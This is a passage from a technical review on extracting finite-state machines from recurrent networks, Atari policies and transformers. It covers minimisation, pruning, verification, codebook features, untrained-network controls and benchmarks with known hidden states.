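| 3. No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 100% | 34 → 5, 100% | 39 → 5, 100% |
| 4. No "000" | 100% | 17 → 4, 100% | 18 → 4, 100% |
| 5. Even number of 0s and of 1s | 100% | 192 → 115, 96% | 316 → 4, 100% |
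| 6. Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 99% | 100 → 12, 98% | 518 → 11, 99% |
| 7. 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 100% | 25 → 5, 100% | 107 → 5, 100% |

Grammar 5 needs four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts. The wider code produced those four, while the narrower code produced 115 and got some strings wrong. The narrower code had enough capacity, since its eight three-valued units have 6,561 possible states. The autoencoder probably learned to reproduce the memory vector on average without fully separating the four combinations, so some vectors received a code that belonged to a different combination.

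A few errors of this kind can make a machine much larger. In the four-state version of the odd-even machine, if E2 wrongly goes to E1 after a 1, then E1 and E2 give different outputs after a 1, so they can't merge. O1 and O2 give different outputs after two 1s, so they can't merge either. One wrong entry out of eight has increased the size of the smallest machine from two states to four. A large extracted machine is therefore weak evidence that the network does anything complicated, and tightening the bottleneck doesn't reliably produce a simpler account.

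The rule for Grammar 6 needs only three states, but the extracted machines have 11 and 12. Some of the extra states may reflect the network's actual computation, since the network was wrong on one test string in 100 and a faithful machine should repeat its mistakes. Koul and colleagues report accuracy but not whether the machine and the network fail on the same strings, so we can't tell.

Recovering the right machine is also limited evidence about how the network works inside, because any policy that solves Blind perfectly will minimise to the same ten states if the conversion works, however the policy counts. The networks seem to have made distinctions that the minimal machines lack. For example, one conversion of the Tracker network had 91 states before minimisation and 10 afterwards. The tests show that the conversion can preserve behaviour exactly and that the minimal machine correctly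 describes the task.

### Six Atari games

The Atari networks had no known answers to compare with. For a memory vector of 32 numbers, Koul and colleagues used codes of 64 or 128 units, so the "narrow" layer was wider than the memory it compressed. The only restriction was that each unit had three allowed values. Sixty-four such units have about 3 × 10^30 combinations, but no converted network visited more than 2,621 of them. The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes for each game:

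| Game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

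Four of the six policies kept all or nearly all of their score, but Breakout and Space Invaders did much worse. The Breakout policy lost about 90% or more of its score when the bottlenecks were inserted, and fine-tuning brought it back to only about half of the original. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to situations that rarely came up in the recordings, the rare-state problem described in the previous section. For example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board in Breakout, but the converted policy never presses it, so the game times out. Larger codes did not solve the problem; the smallest pair of code sizes gave the best final score.

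Minimisation didn't reduce the score further in either game. In Breakout, an eight-state machine scored 423, the same as the converted network with 1,898 states. Checking the small machine only against the converted network would reveal no fault, although both leave out something the original network could do.

For Atari, Koul and colleagues compared scores rather than individual actions. Many different sequences of moves can win Pong by 21 to 0, so it is unknown how closely even the four successful conversions reproduce the original networks' behaviour.

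Koul and colleagues used the minimal machines to classify how each policy used memory. The Freeway machine had one state and always moved up. The Bowling machine had a single observation symbol, so it played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop whatever appeared on the screen. Such a policy is called open-loop because its actions depend only on the time step. In the Pong machine, the observation alone determined the next state, and the researchers concluded that the policy reacted to the screen without using memory. They found that the policies for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing used both memory and observations, but they did not try to work out what the individual states meant.

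The conclusion about Pong depends heavily on the table's empty cells. With 380 states and 374 observations, the table has 142,120 cells, and a policy that plays much the same game every time fills few of them. If nearly every state occurs with its own observation, the algorithm can easily build a machine in which the observation alone determines the action. Such a machine shows that memory was unnecessary in the recorded games, but not whether the network used it.

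### What minimisation merges

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) tried to understand such machines in more depth and found the minimal ones nearly useless for this. They checked which game frames led into each state and found that a single state often covered situations a person would consider quite different. In the minimal machine for Ms. Pac-Man, for example, one state covered an early frame with most of the food left, a mid-game frame with no ghost nearby, a frame with a ghost very close, and a late frame with little food left. Minimisation can merge such situations if the resulting actions are compatible. The lending model that merged its two reasons for refusal lost information in the same way.

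Merging states also made the machines harder to follow. Danesh and colleagues call a state a decision point if what happens next depends on the observation. One of their Breakout machines had 2,479 states but only 4 decision points. Its minimal version had 8 states, all of them decision points, so a reader would have to understand many connected branches, most of which were not in the original machine.

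The results also suggest that minimisation can change behaviour. On Lunar Lander, a landing task with random variation, the full machines scored 180.4 and 204.9 for two code sizes, while the minimal ones scored 165 and 147. Machines that were equivalent in every situation would have the same expected score. A plausible explanation is that new landings depended on table cells that had been empty before minimisation, where the minimisation algorithm had been free to choose the next state. In the Atari games, which had no random variation, the scores did not change.

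Danesh and colleagues therefore went back to the full machine and simplified only its diagram, leaving the machine's behavior unchanged. They replaced each run of states without branches with a single arrow labelled with its length, and they combined parallel arrows between the same two states. They also unrolled loops that the policy always followed once and collapsed the parts at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. For a Bowling machine with 630 states and 552 observations, the simplified diagram showed 5 decision points and their order.

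To find out what a decision depends on, they compared pairs of frames that led to different branches and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference in the code. In one Pong machine, a single decision point chose between three loops at the start of each round. Two frames that led to different loops looked almost identical, but the branch depended on the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds.

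### Functional pruning

The choice between the Pong loops seemed to have no strategic purpose, so Danesh and colleagues devised a test for unnecessary branches. Functional pruning takes each decision point in turn and tries to remove its branches, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken the removed branch, it has to take the most common one instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the removal becomes permanent, and otherwise the branch goes back. They ran this on seven deterministic Atari games, in which the same actions always have the same results, and on three control tasks with random variation. Each cell gives the results for the smaller and the larger code:

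| Task | States before pruning | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 / 630 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 / 1,097 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Breakout | 2,479 / 1,659 | 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 404 / 404 | 404 / 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 / 895 | 43 / 34 | 0 / 0 | 3,060 / 3,060 | 3,060 / 3,080 |
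| Pong | 383 / 384 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 / 2,244 | 46 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 2,580 / 2,580 | 2,580 / 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 / 1,914 | 102 / 35 | 0 / 0 | 1,820 / 1,820 | 1,820 / 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 / 8 | 6 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 / 42 | 9 / 79 | 2 / 2 | −77.1 / −77.1 | −80.7 / −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 / 1,389 | 195 / 249 | 184 / 230 | 180.4 / 204.9 | 172.2 / 197.3 |

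(The 79 for Acrobot must be a mistake in the published table, because that machine has only 42 states.)

Pruning reduced all seven Atari policies to fixed sequences of actions, with no loss of score. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with policies trained by a newer algorithm, R2D2. Some of these were far stronger (381,000 points versus 2,580 in one Seaquest comparison), but pruning still reduced the R2D2 policies to fixed sequences in every game.

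The control tasks gave different results. The machine for CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart, kept two main states, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. It left the first when the pole's velocity passed a threshold, which is an easy strategy to understand. The Lunar Lander machines kept 184 and 230 decision points. Danesh and colleagues could explain some of these, such as an initial choice of engine based on the craft's velocity, but could not briefly describe a whole machine.

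The Atari machines are readable, but they are weak evidence of whether the policies can play in general. The Boxing machine had 1,274 states, 1,270 observations and no decision points, which makes it close to a recording of one match. It scores 100 as long as the opponent does exactly the same thing every time, but it could not respond if the opponent moved differently. Its structure is simple partly because the game is deterministic, which gives the policy almost nothing to react to.

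Danesh and colleagues point out that some fixed sequence of actions always exists for a deterministic game, but that a network need not learn one, and most of theirs did branch on observations before pruning. When they tried Atari games with random variation, the machines became hard to analyse. Episodes shared some states, but most of the states in each episode appeared in no other. They could not tell whether the conversion had failed to find common structure or the networks had memorised many separate sequences and followed whichever was closest to the current situation. The second possibility would count against the claim that readable states come with better generalisation, because the original network would have no compact strategy to extract.

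Pruning also does not show that the Atari networks ignore the screen. Danesh and colleagues give the example of a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. Pruning would remove the choice, because forcing the driver to take one route makes the trip no worse. But anyone who wants to predict the driver's route still has to know the temperature. Similarly, the unpruned Pong machine takes different loops in odd and even rounds, and the pruned one does not. The pruned machine shows what winning requires, but it is a less faithful account of how the converted network wins.

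Even a state with no branches is weak evidence that the network ignores its input, because the network may never have received a different observation in that state. This is probably why the two studies describe Pong in opposite ways. Koul and colleagues found a policy that needs the screen but no memory, while Danesh and colleagues found one that can play without the screen. In a deterministic game, either the current frame or the time elapsed is enough to determine the next move, so both machines can win. An interchange test could distinguish them. It would give the network a frame from another moment, leave its memory unchanged, and check whether its action changes. Neither study reports such a test.

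### Later work: verifying the extracted machine

Few researchers have extracted state machines from policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three works that represent a policy as a state machine or automaton, including one in which a student policy of this form learns from a teacher. Some of the problems that Danesh and colleagues found also occur outside games. Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, converted a network that holds an underwater platform in position against currents stronger than its thrusters. Even the minimised machine was too large to read, so they kept only the states that the platform visited under many different patterns of current. In about 70% of test episodes, the platform cycled between some of these states, each of which corresponded to thrusters working at their limit. This pattern is real, but a diagram that omits most states can no longer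 replace the network, and Lu and Liu say that they still do not fully understand it.

Most later work uses the extracted machine for a different purpose, verification. It is very hard to prove anything about a recurrent network's behaviour, but a program can check a finite-state machine exhaustively, given a formal model of the environment. If the machine passes, engineers can use it in place of the network. Its faithfulness to the network then no longer matters much, because the guarantee applies to the machine itself.

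*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) adapts quantised bottleneck insertion to check policies for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model tasks where the agent sees only part of the true situation. The method extracts a finite-state controller, which resembles a Moore machine but can choose actions at random and take the latest observation into account. A checker then calculates whether the controller meets a requirement, such as reaching a goal with a probability of at least 90%. In the paper's small example, three places look identical to the agent. A controller with one memory state that always moves up reaches the goal a third of the time, while one with two memory states can alternate between up and down and meets the requirement.

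When a controller fails, Carr and colleagues examine its choices in the situations responsible. If the choices are close to random, they assume that the network lacks training and give it more data. If the choices are definite but wrong, they enlarge the bottleneck by allowing the controller more memory states. On a grid with 625 positions, the resulting controller reached the goal at an average cost of 35.3 with 16 memory states, whereas an earlier method with a hand-designed memory of 24 states had a cost of 531. They describe their results as within 2% of optimal, but their table has larger gaps, such as a cost of 13.29 on one maze that another solver completed for 12.04.

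*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to tasks whose probabilities are known only within a range. The method extracts a controller, calculates exactly which probabilities in the range would make it perform worst, and trains the network further on that worst case before extracting again. The exact calculation requires the extracted controller, because simulating the network could only estimate its performance.

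*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2018 method. It identifies three weaknesses of three-valued codes: the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of units, transitions between states can't be random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. Its replacement layer has one unit for each memory state and outputs the probability of moving to each, so the researcher sets the number of states directly. Training uses the Gumbel softmax, a smooth approximation to a random choice, instead of the straight-through estimator.

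They compare this with Alergia, an older algorithm that arranges recorded histories in a tree and merges those that lead to statistically similar behaviour. Here are some of their results, where higher values are better and the numbers in brackets are memory states:

| Task | Possible observations | Network | Alergia | Gumbel softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
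| Rocks | 2,700 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| Network, largest version | 3,700 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| Evade | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| Drone | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

Three memory states were enough to keep most of the network's performance. But a controller needs an entry for every combination of memory state and observation, so the maze takes 66 entries and Evade takes about 474,000. A person could read the maze table, but the Evade table is too large to use without a program. Hudák and colleagues also train the controller to copy the network's actions but judge the result by its value on the task. Like the Atari scores, this value doesn't measure how closely the controller copies those actions.

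In Hudák and colleagues' harder experiments, a single controller had to work across many variants of a task. The extracted controllers performed worse than the networks, and in one obstacle-avoidance task the gap widened as the network improved. To find the cause, they trained the same replacement architecture without the discrete layer, a useful control that the Atari studies lacked. This version matched the original network's performance, so the loss came from the limited memory rather than from poor training. The result suggests that the success with three states depended on tasks that required little memory.

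In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) avoid part of the extraction problem by designing the network to resemble a state machine from the start. In one version, the network's memory is a list of probabilities over possible states, and each input symbol has its own table of transition probabilities. They extract a machine by choosing the most probable transition for each state and symbol. The network reads and writes symbols on an unlimited grid, so it can carry out procedures that a finite-state machine alone cannot.

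Papazov and colleagues trained their networks on records of an expert program's observations and actions, without showing them the program's internal states. For binary addition, 25 records of numbers with at most three digits were enough to train networks that passed tests on numbers with 5,000 digits. The researchers then proved that the extracted machines for addition, multiplication and the simulation of arbitrary Turing machines are exactly equivalent to the expert programs on inputs of any length, which no finite set of tests could establish. For the trained networks themselves, the proof requires further assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers support with experiments but do not prove.

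## Benchmarks in which the true states are known

The Atari policies came with no correct state machine, so nobody could check whether the extracted ones were right. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network on data from a process they designed. They then know the process's state at every step, how often each transition should occur and what each state should produce. A readable model can match the network's outputs and still fail a comparison with these facts, for example because it uses one code for two true states. Intervention tests also become stricter, because researchers know exactly what the model should output when they force it into a chosen state.

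The known states belong to the process, however, and a network may predict the process well without tracking them. In the Mode Counter tests, for instance, recovering the right machine was only weak evidence of how the network counted. There is some theoretical reason to expect a recurrent network's states to match the true ones. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey about regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. Casey proved that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its internal states to correspond to the machine's. But most of the benchmarks below use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer can use all the earlier input at every step, so it doesn't need to carry a state forward.

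### Codebook features and the 100-state machine

Tamkin and colleagues built a random machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state leads to 10 randomly chosen states with equal probability. A four-layer transformer reads the machine's path as a string of digits, so that 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and has to predict each next digit. The team inserted codebooks after the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and in most versions also after its MLP blocks, which process each position separately. They then trained the whole network further. These are the results, where "valid transitions" is the share of moves in sequences generated by the model that the machine allows:

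| Codebooks | Codes active in each | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLPs (the model they interpreted) | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLPs | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLPs | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLPs | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

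Next-digit accuracy was about one percentage point lower in the interpreted model than in the original network, but the share of transitions that broke the machine's rules rose from 3.23% to 36.35%. The interpreted model had still learned a good deal about the machine, since about 64% of its transitions were valid, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The two measures can diverge like this because next-digit accuracy checks only the model's top guess. The machine moves at random, so even a perfect model is often wrong. The 1,000 possible transitions include only 686 different combinations of a state and the next state's first digit, so if all states are equally common, someone who knows the machine perfectly can guess the second digit correctly at most 68.6% of the time. The first digit is much harder to guess. Suppose the most likely next digit has a probability of 30%. A model that lowers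 this to 20%, and moves a third of the total probability to digits the machine never produces, may still have the same top guess. Its accuracy then doesn't change, but when it generates a sequence, it draws forbidden digits a third of the time.

The codebooks had enough capacity, since one code out of 10,000 can carry 13.3 bits and identifying one of 100 states takes 6.6. The limit seems to be the solution that training found, as with Grammar 5 in the Tomita tests. More active codes bring the model closer to the original, but a person would have to read up to 128 codes from each codebook at every position. Restricting only the attention heads barely hurts performance, probably because it leaves the MLP blocks continuous, and interventions showed that these blocks hold most of the information about the state.

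Experiments on the 100-state machine also show how much the network has to adapt to its codebooks. With codebooks on attention only, the share of valid transitions fell from 96.39% to 58.48% when Tamkin and colleagues froze the network and trained only the codebooks on the task. It fell to 43.44% when they trained the codebooks only to reconstruct the frozen network's activations, which is how researchers usually fit a replacement model.

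### What the codes represent

Many codes in the interpreted model have a clear meaning. Some activate on the second digit of one particular state, and others on a particular digit when it follows a particular state. Tamkin and colleagues measured the precision of the state codes, meaning the share of a code's activations that fall on its own state, and found an average of 97.1%. The best single neuron for each state averaged 70.5% when its threshold was set to detect the same share of that state's occurrences as the code did. Single neurons are a fairly weak baseline, because a network can store a state along a direction that combines many neurons. A probe trained on all 128 neurons would have been a harder test.

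The match between codes and states weakens in the later layers. The last MLP block uses only 247 of its codes, although there are 100 states and 686 state-digit combinations to distinguish. Histories that share a code tend to have similar distributions over the next digit. Some of this merging is harmless. If states 40 and 17 can both move to 59 but to no other state in the fifties, then 9 must follow both 40-5 and 17-5, and the two histories are equivalent from then on. Merging histories whose distributions are similar but not identical produces errors, which may account for some of the invalid transitions, though the paper doesn't test this.

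To see whether the codes affect the output, the team replaced the active codes with those of another state and compared the predictions with the correct ones for that state. Across 500 random changes, replacing the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the prediction almost all the way to the new state. Replacing the codes for a state and a digit made the predicted and correct distributions nearly identical. Replacing codes in only one MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. These results are good evidence that the codes help produce the adapted network's predictions and that the network stores the state redundantly in several layers. Someone who reads or edits one code is therefore working with only part of the state.

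### The same method in language models

Ordinary text has no known states, so Tamkin and colleagues could only compare performance and try out the codes. They used a small model trained on children's stories and a model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better:

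| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, no codebook | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| Stories, attention, 8 codes (interpreted) | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| Stories, MLPs, 100 codes | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| Wikipedia, no codebook | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| Wikipedia, attention, 8 codes (interpreted) | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| Wikipedia, attention, 64 codes | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| Wikipedia, MLPs, 100 codes | 3.03 | 42.47% |
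| Wikipedia, MLPs split into 16 groups, 64 codes each | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| Wikipedia, smaller model (160 million parameters), no codebook | 2.72 | 46.75% |

The paper calls the loss in performance modest, but the interpreted Wikipedia model does no better than an unrestricted model less than half its size. The 100-state result is another reason for caution about these figures, because next-token accuracy fell by about four points here and nobody can count how many forbidden transitions that involves.

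The codes influence what the models write. When the team activated codes associated with football, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5%, and to 95% when they filled eight attention heads entirely with copies of those codes. The model would hardly ever enter that last state by itself, so the 95% result doesn't show how strongly the codes normally affect the text. The codes are also sometimes hard to interpret. One code for fighting became active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

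### The untrained-network control

The codebook study changed the network to make its states discrete. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) instead looked for discrete states in the ordinary activations of an unmodified network. It is a small, single-author study, but it includes a control that is often missing from other studies.

The data come from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. The model moves between states at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. X kept the transition probabilities fixed and varied how much the symbols reveal about the state. The first state emits its most likely symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard version, where all four states emit the symbols in similar proportions. He trained five two-layer transformers on each version and stopped training each one when its loss came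 within 0.02 nats per symbol of the lowest achievable (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

He then sorted each network's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states using labelled data, and counted how often activations moved from one cluster to another in new sequences. The table shows the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and the recovered ones, averaged over the four states, so lower is better. The shuffled control puts the recovered states in random order, and the random control assigns states by chance:

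| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, an identical network with random weights did about as well as the trained one, and the difference of 0.006 was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). The easy result is therefore not strong evidence that the network learned the state machine, although it looks strong when compared only with the shuffled and random controls. An untrained transformer still passes on information about recent symbols, which nearly determine the state in the easy version. Training clearly improved the recovered transitions only in the medium version.

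The same control undermines evidence from linear probes, a popular method that tests whether a simple formula can predict some quantity from the activations. X used a linear probe to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the four hidden states. In the easy version, the probe explained 92.5% of the variance in these probabilities. Probes on the untrained networks and probes given only the last four symbols were about as accurate.

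The interventions follow the same pattern as the transitions. X replaced an activation with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the network's output with the exact symbol probabilities for that state:

| Version | No change | Correct cluster | Wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, using the correct cluster brings the output much closer to the target, though not all the way. In the hard version, the choice of cluster hardly matters. X suggests that the hard networks may use a smoother representation without four distinct regions. A simpler possible explanation is that they have no recoverable states because they never learned to track any. By calculation from the published probabilities, even a predictor that was told the true hidden state would beat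 one that always gives the average symbol frequencies by only about 0.019 nats, so a network that ignored its input completely could have met the 0.02 threshold.

A perfect network would track four continuously varying probabilities here, one for each hidden state, rather than four discrete states. Before seeing the next symbol, an ideal observer of the easy version can correctly identify the current hidden state only 55.7% of the time. Sorting the probabilities into four clusters merges cases such as "probably the first state" and "almost certainly the first state", which loses information the network needs. A good predictor of a discrete process may therefore not be discrete itself.

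Using a sparse autoencoder gave recovery scores of 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416, all slightly or clearly worse than those from the raw activations. A second set of transition probabilities produced the same decline from easy to hard. The study gives the clustering method the correct number of states and examines one layer of very small networks. X says that the study supports no claims about large language models.

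### Maps of an environment

A model can be highly accurate and still have the wrong set of states, even when the bottleneck is part of the model. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on random walks through rooms of 15 by 20 squares. The squares have only four colours, and one four-by-four patch appears twice, so the colour of a square doesn't reveal its position. At each step, the model replaces the transformer's output with one of 1,000 codes, then uses the code and the next action to predict the next colour.

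After training, the researchers counted which codes followed which after each action. Frequent transitions became the edges of a map. To test it, they chose two places that an agent had visited and asked a standard path-finding program for a shorter route between them than the one the agent had taken. The map score below is a normalised distance from the true map, where 0 means that they are identical apart from labels:

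| Model | Colour accuracy | Shorter valid route found | Map distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.00% | 29.53% | – |
| Code trained to predict 1 step ahead | 98.94% | 6.61% | 0.532 |
| Code trained to predict 3 steps ahead | 99.06% | 99.55% | 0.124 |
| Code trained to predict the next colour and next code | 98.74% | 99.20% | 0.118 |

All four models predict colours almost perfectly, but one of the maps is nearly useless. A code that only has to predict the next colour can represent two distant squares if their neighbours have the same colours. The map then joins two parts of the room that aren't connected. Myhill–Nerode equivalence requires two states to agree on every continuation, of which one-step training checks only those of length one. Predicting three steps ahead separates nearly all the squares.

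The merged codes do not reduce accuracy because the transformer works out each new code from the full history of colours and actions, without using the previous code. The good maps describe the room accurately, and their nodes correspond to codes that the model uses to make its next prediction. But the edges only record which codes followed one another. The model doesn't use them to work out its next code, so replacing one code with another would change the next prediction but not the later ones.

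Dedieu and colleagues also tried four codebooks side by side. This made training faster, and in simulated 3D rooms it was the only version that trained successfully. A simple classifier could predict one codebook's choice from the other three 85% of the time in the coloured rooms and 99% of the time in the 3D rooms, so the codebooks did not each represent a different aspect of the position. A state in these models is a group of similar code combinations, and the individual codes have little separate meaning.

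### Programs read from the weights

A stricter design restricts a network's operations as well as its states. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which stores its intermediate results as separate numbers instead of mixing them in one vector. Each attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP normally takes two numbers and returns one. Each module starts training with a soft mixture of possible inputs, which training gradually sharpens until the module selects definite ones.

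The researchers then translate the network piece by piece. For each attention head, they test whether it always copies from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest recent value. For each MLP, they run a program that searches for a short formula matching its inputs and outputs. They start from the network's final output and work backwards, replacing each number with the rule that produces it. For the task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits, x and y, is 1, the result simplifies to

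x + y − 2xy

which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The exceptions were binary addition (99%), checking brackets (98%), division by three (67%) and a physics task about a magnetic field (2%). Several tasks require less memory than they seem to, because the network receives its earlier answers as input. In a simulation of a spring, for example, the extracted rule calculates each position from the two before it, so the network doesn't have to store a state. Zhang and colleagues trained on sequences of length 10 and left out tasks whose rules their formula search can't express. They measured the programs' accuracy on test data but did not prove the programs equivalent to the networks.

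One of their experiments, which bears directly on faithfulness, trained a network to find the larger of two numbers. The network normally learns the formula y + max(0, x − y). When the researchers removed the MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head, and the extracted program changed accordingly. The two programs always give the same answer, so a method that only fitted the outputs could not have told them apart. This is better evidence that extraction follows the network's own steps than a high task score, although the architecture makes those steps easy to extract by keeping them separate.

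### Which guarantees reach the running network

Proof is possible for some extracted machines, and it can rule out errors that testing misses. Papazov and colleagues studied controllers trained to do arithmetic from the steps of an expert program that writes on a grid. They constructed faulty controllers that stop too early on long inputs but reproduce every step of the expert on all inputs of the training lengths, so testing on short numbers can't expose them. The faulty controller needs 14 states for addition, compared with 11 for the correct one, and 38 for multiplication, compared with 32. Most of the trained networks with enough capacity to represent the faulty controllers still learned a rule that worked on long inputs, for reasons that the researchers can't yet explain.

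If two ordinary finite-state machines agree on every string up to a certain length, which depends on how many states they have, they are guaranteed to agree on all strings. Papazov and colleagues prove that no general procedure can calculate such a length for machines that can write on an unlimited grid. They therefore used a separate proof for each of eight extracted controllers. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked the arguments, and a program verified the finite lists of transitions.

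These proofs connect the extracted machine to the expert program. Connecting it to the neural network takes a further assumption, which depends on how the researchers extracted the machine:

| Extraction method | What the proof covers | What must also hold for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Group nearby hidden states and read off the transitions | The extracted machine, on all valid inputs | Further runs never change the extracted graph |
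| Take the most probable transition for each state and symbol | The extracted machine, on all valid inputs | The network's state always stays close enough to the machine's state |

With the second method, "close enough" has an exact meaning. Let μ be the smallest lead that the correct action ever has over a competitor when the network is exactly in one of the machine's states. Let ε be the largest total deviation from that state, and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. The network always chooses the same action as the machine if

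μ > ε + 2ρ

For example, a lead of 0.5 is safe if the deviation never exceeds 0.1 and rounding errors never exceed 0.01. This is hard to guarantee because a small deviation could grow over millions of steps. In one experiment with the grouping method, the extracted graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. Anyone who wants to explain or certify the neural network itself has to rely on one of these assumptions.

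### What small processes can show about large models

A process whose true states are known is most useful for showing that a method or measure doesn't work, because a test that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to become reliable under worse ones. If next-digit accuracy fails to reveal that a third of a model's transitions are invalid, there is no reason to trust it in a language model, where invalid transitions can't be seen directly. If an untrained network yields a convincing transition table, a study of a larger network also needs an untrained network as a control.

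Success on these benchmarks carries over much less well to real data. Their designers knew how many states to look for, or chose tasks that their readable format could express, and nobody has a comparable list of states for English text. Ginn and colleagues trained recurrent networks on real data to inflect words, turning "run" into "runs", for example. They then converted the networks to finite-state transducers, which are state machines that rewrite one string as another. Linguistics students had already built such machines by hand for the same languages, work that takes an expert about 40 hours per machine. In 9 of the 22 languages compared, the extracted machine's accuracy came within five percentage points of the handmade one's. In others it was far behind, with 53% against 100% for Swahili and 38% against 78% for Tagalog. Even these tasks had rules that people could write down, and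 the scores measured accuracy on the task rather than agreement with the network.

For claims about large language models, X proposes that researchers specify the candidate state independently, hold some examples out of the fitting, and check whether the visible text or the architecture already explains the pattern. The state could be, for example, the subject of a sentence or whose turn it is to speak in a dialogue. Such a study would test one state variable at a time, and passing would not show what else the model computes.

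## Training experiments: do constrained learners do better on unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest way to test whether a bottleneck improves generalisation is to train two networks on the same data, one with a bottleneck and one without, and compare them on inputs unlike those in the training set. Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because the constrained network often also gets extra supervision, a different architecture or a different training procedure, any of which could explain why it does better. Studies also use different constraints, with some imposing discrete states and others only reducing the number of units.

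### States taught one step at a time

The best scores come from Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. They trained networks to carry out six standard algorithms on graphs (sets of nodes connected by edges), including one that finds the shortest paths from a starting node. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 1,600.

The network works in steps. At each step, every node receives a message from a neighbour and updates its state. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova imposed three constraints:

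- Every node and edge is always in one of a finite set of states, which is the same for graphs of any size.
- Each node takes its message from a single neighbour. Ordinary attention averages over all neighbours, and the average becomes diluted in large graphs. If the right neighbour's score is 3 higher than all the others, it gets 69% of the weight among 10 neighbours but only 2% among 1,000.
- Continuous numbers, such as edge lengths, stay outside the states. The network uses them only to choose between neighbours that are otherwise equally important, and the states determine when to copy, add or increment them.

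The discrete network scored 100% on every task at every size. These are the scores of the Pointer Graph Network, the stronger of the two baselines that they tested on large graphs:

| Task | Nodes correct, 16-node graphs | Nodes correct, 1,600-node graphs | Whole graphs correct, 16 nodes | Whole graphs correct, 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 0% |
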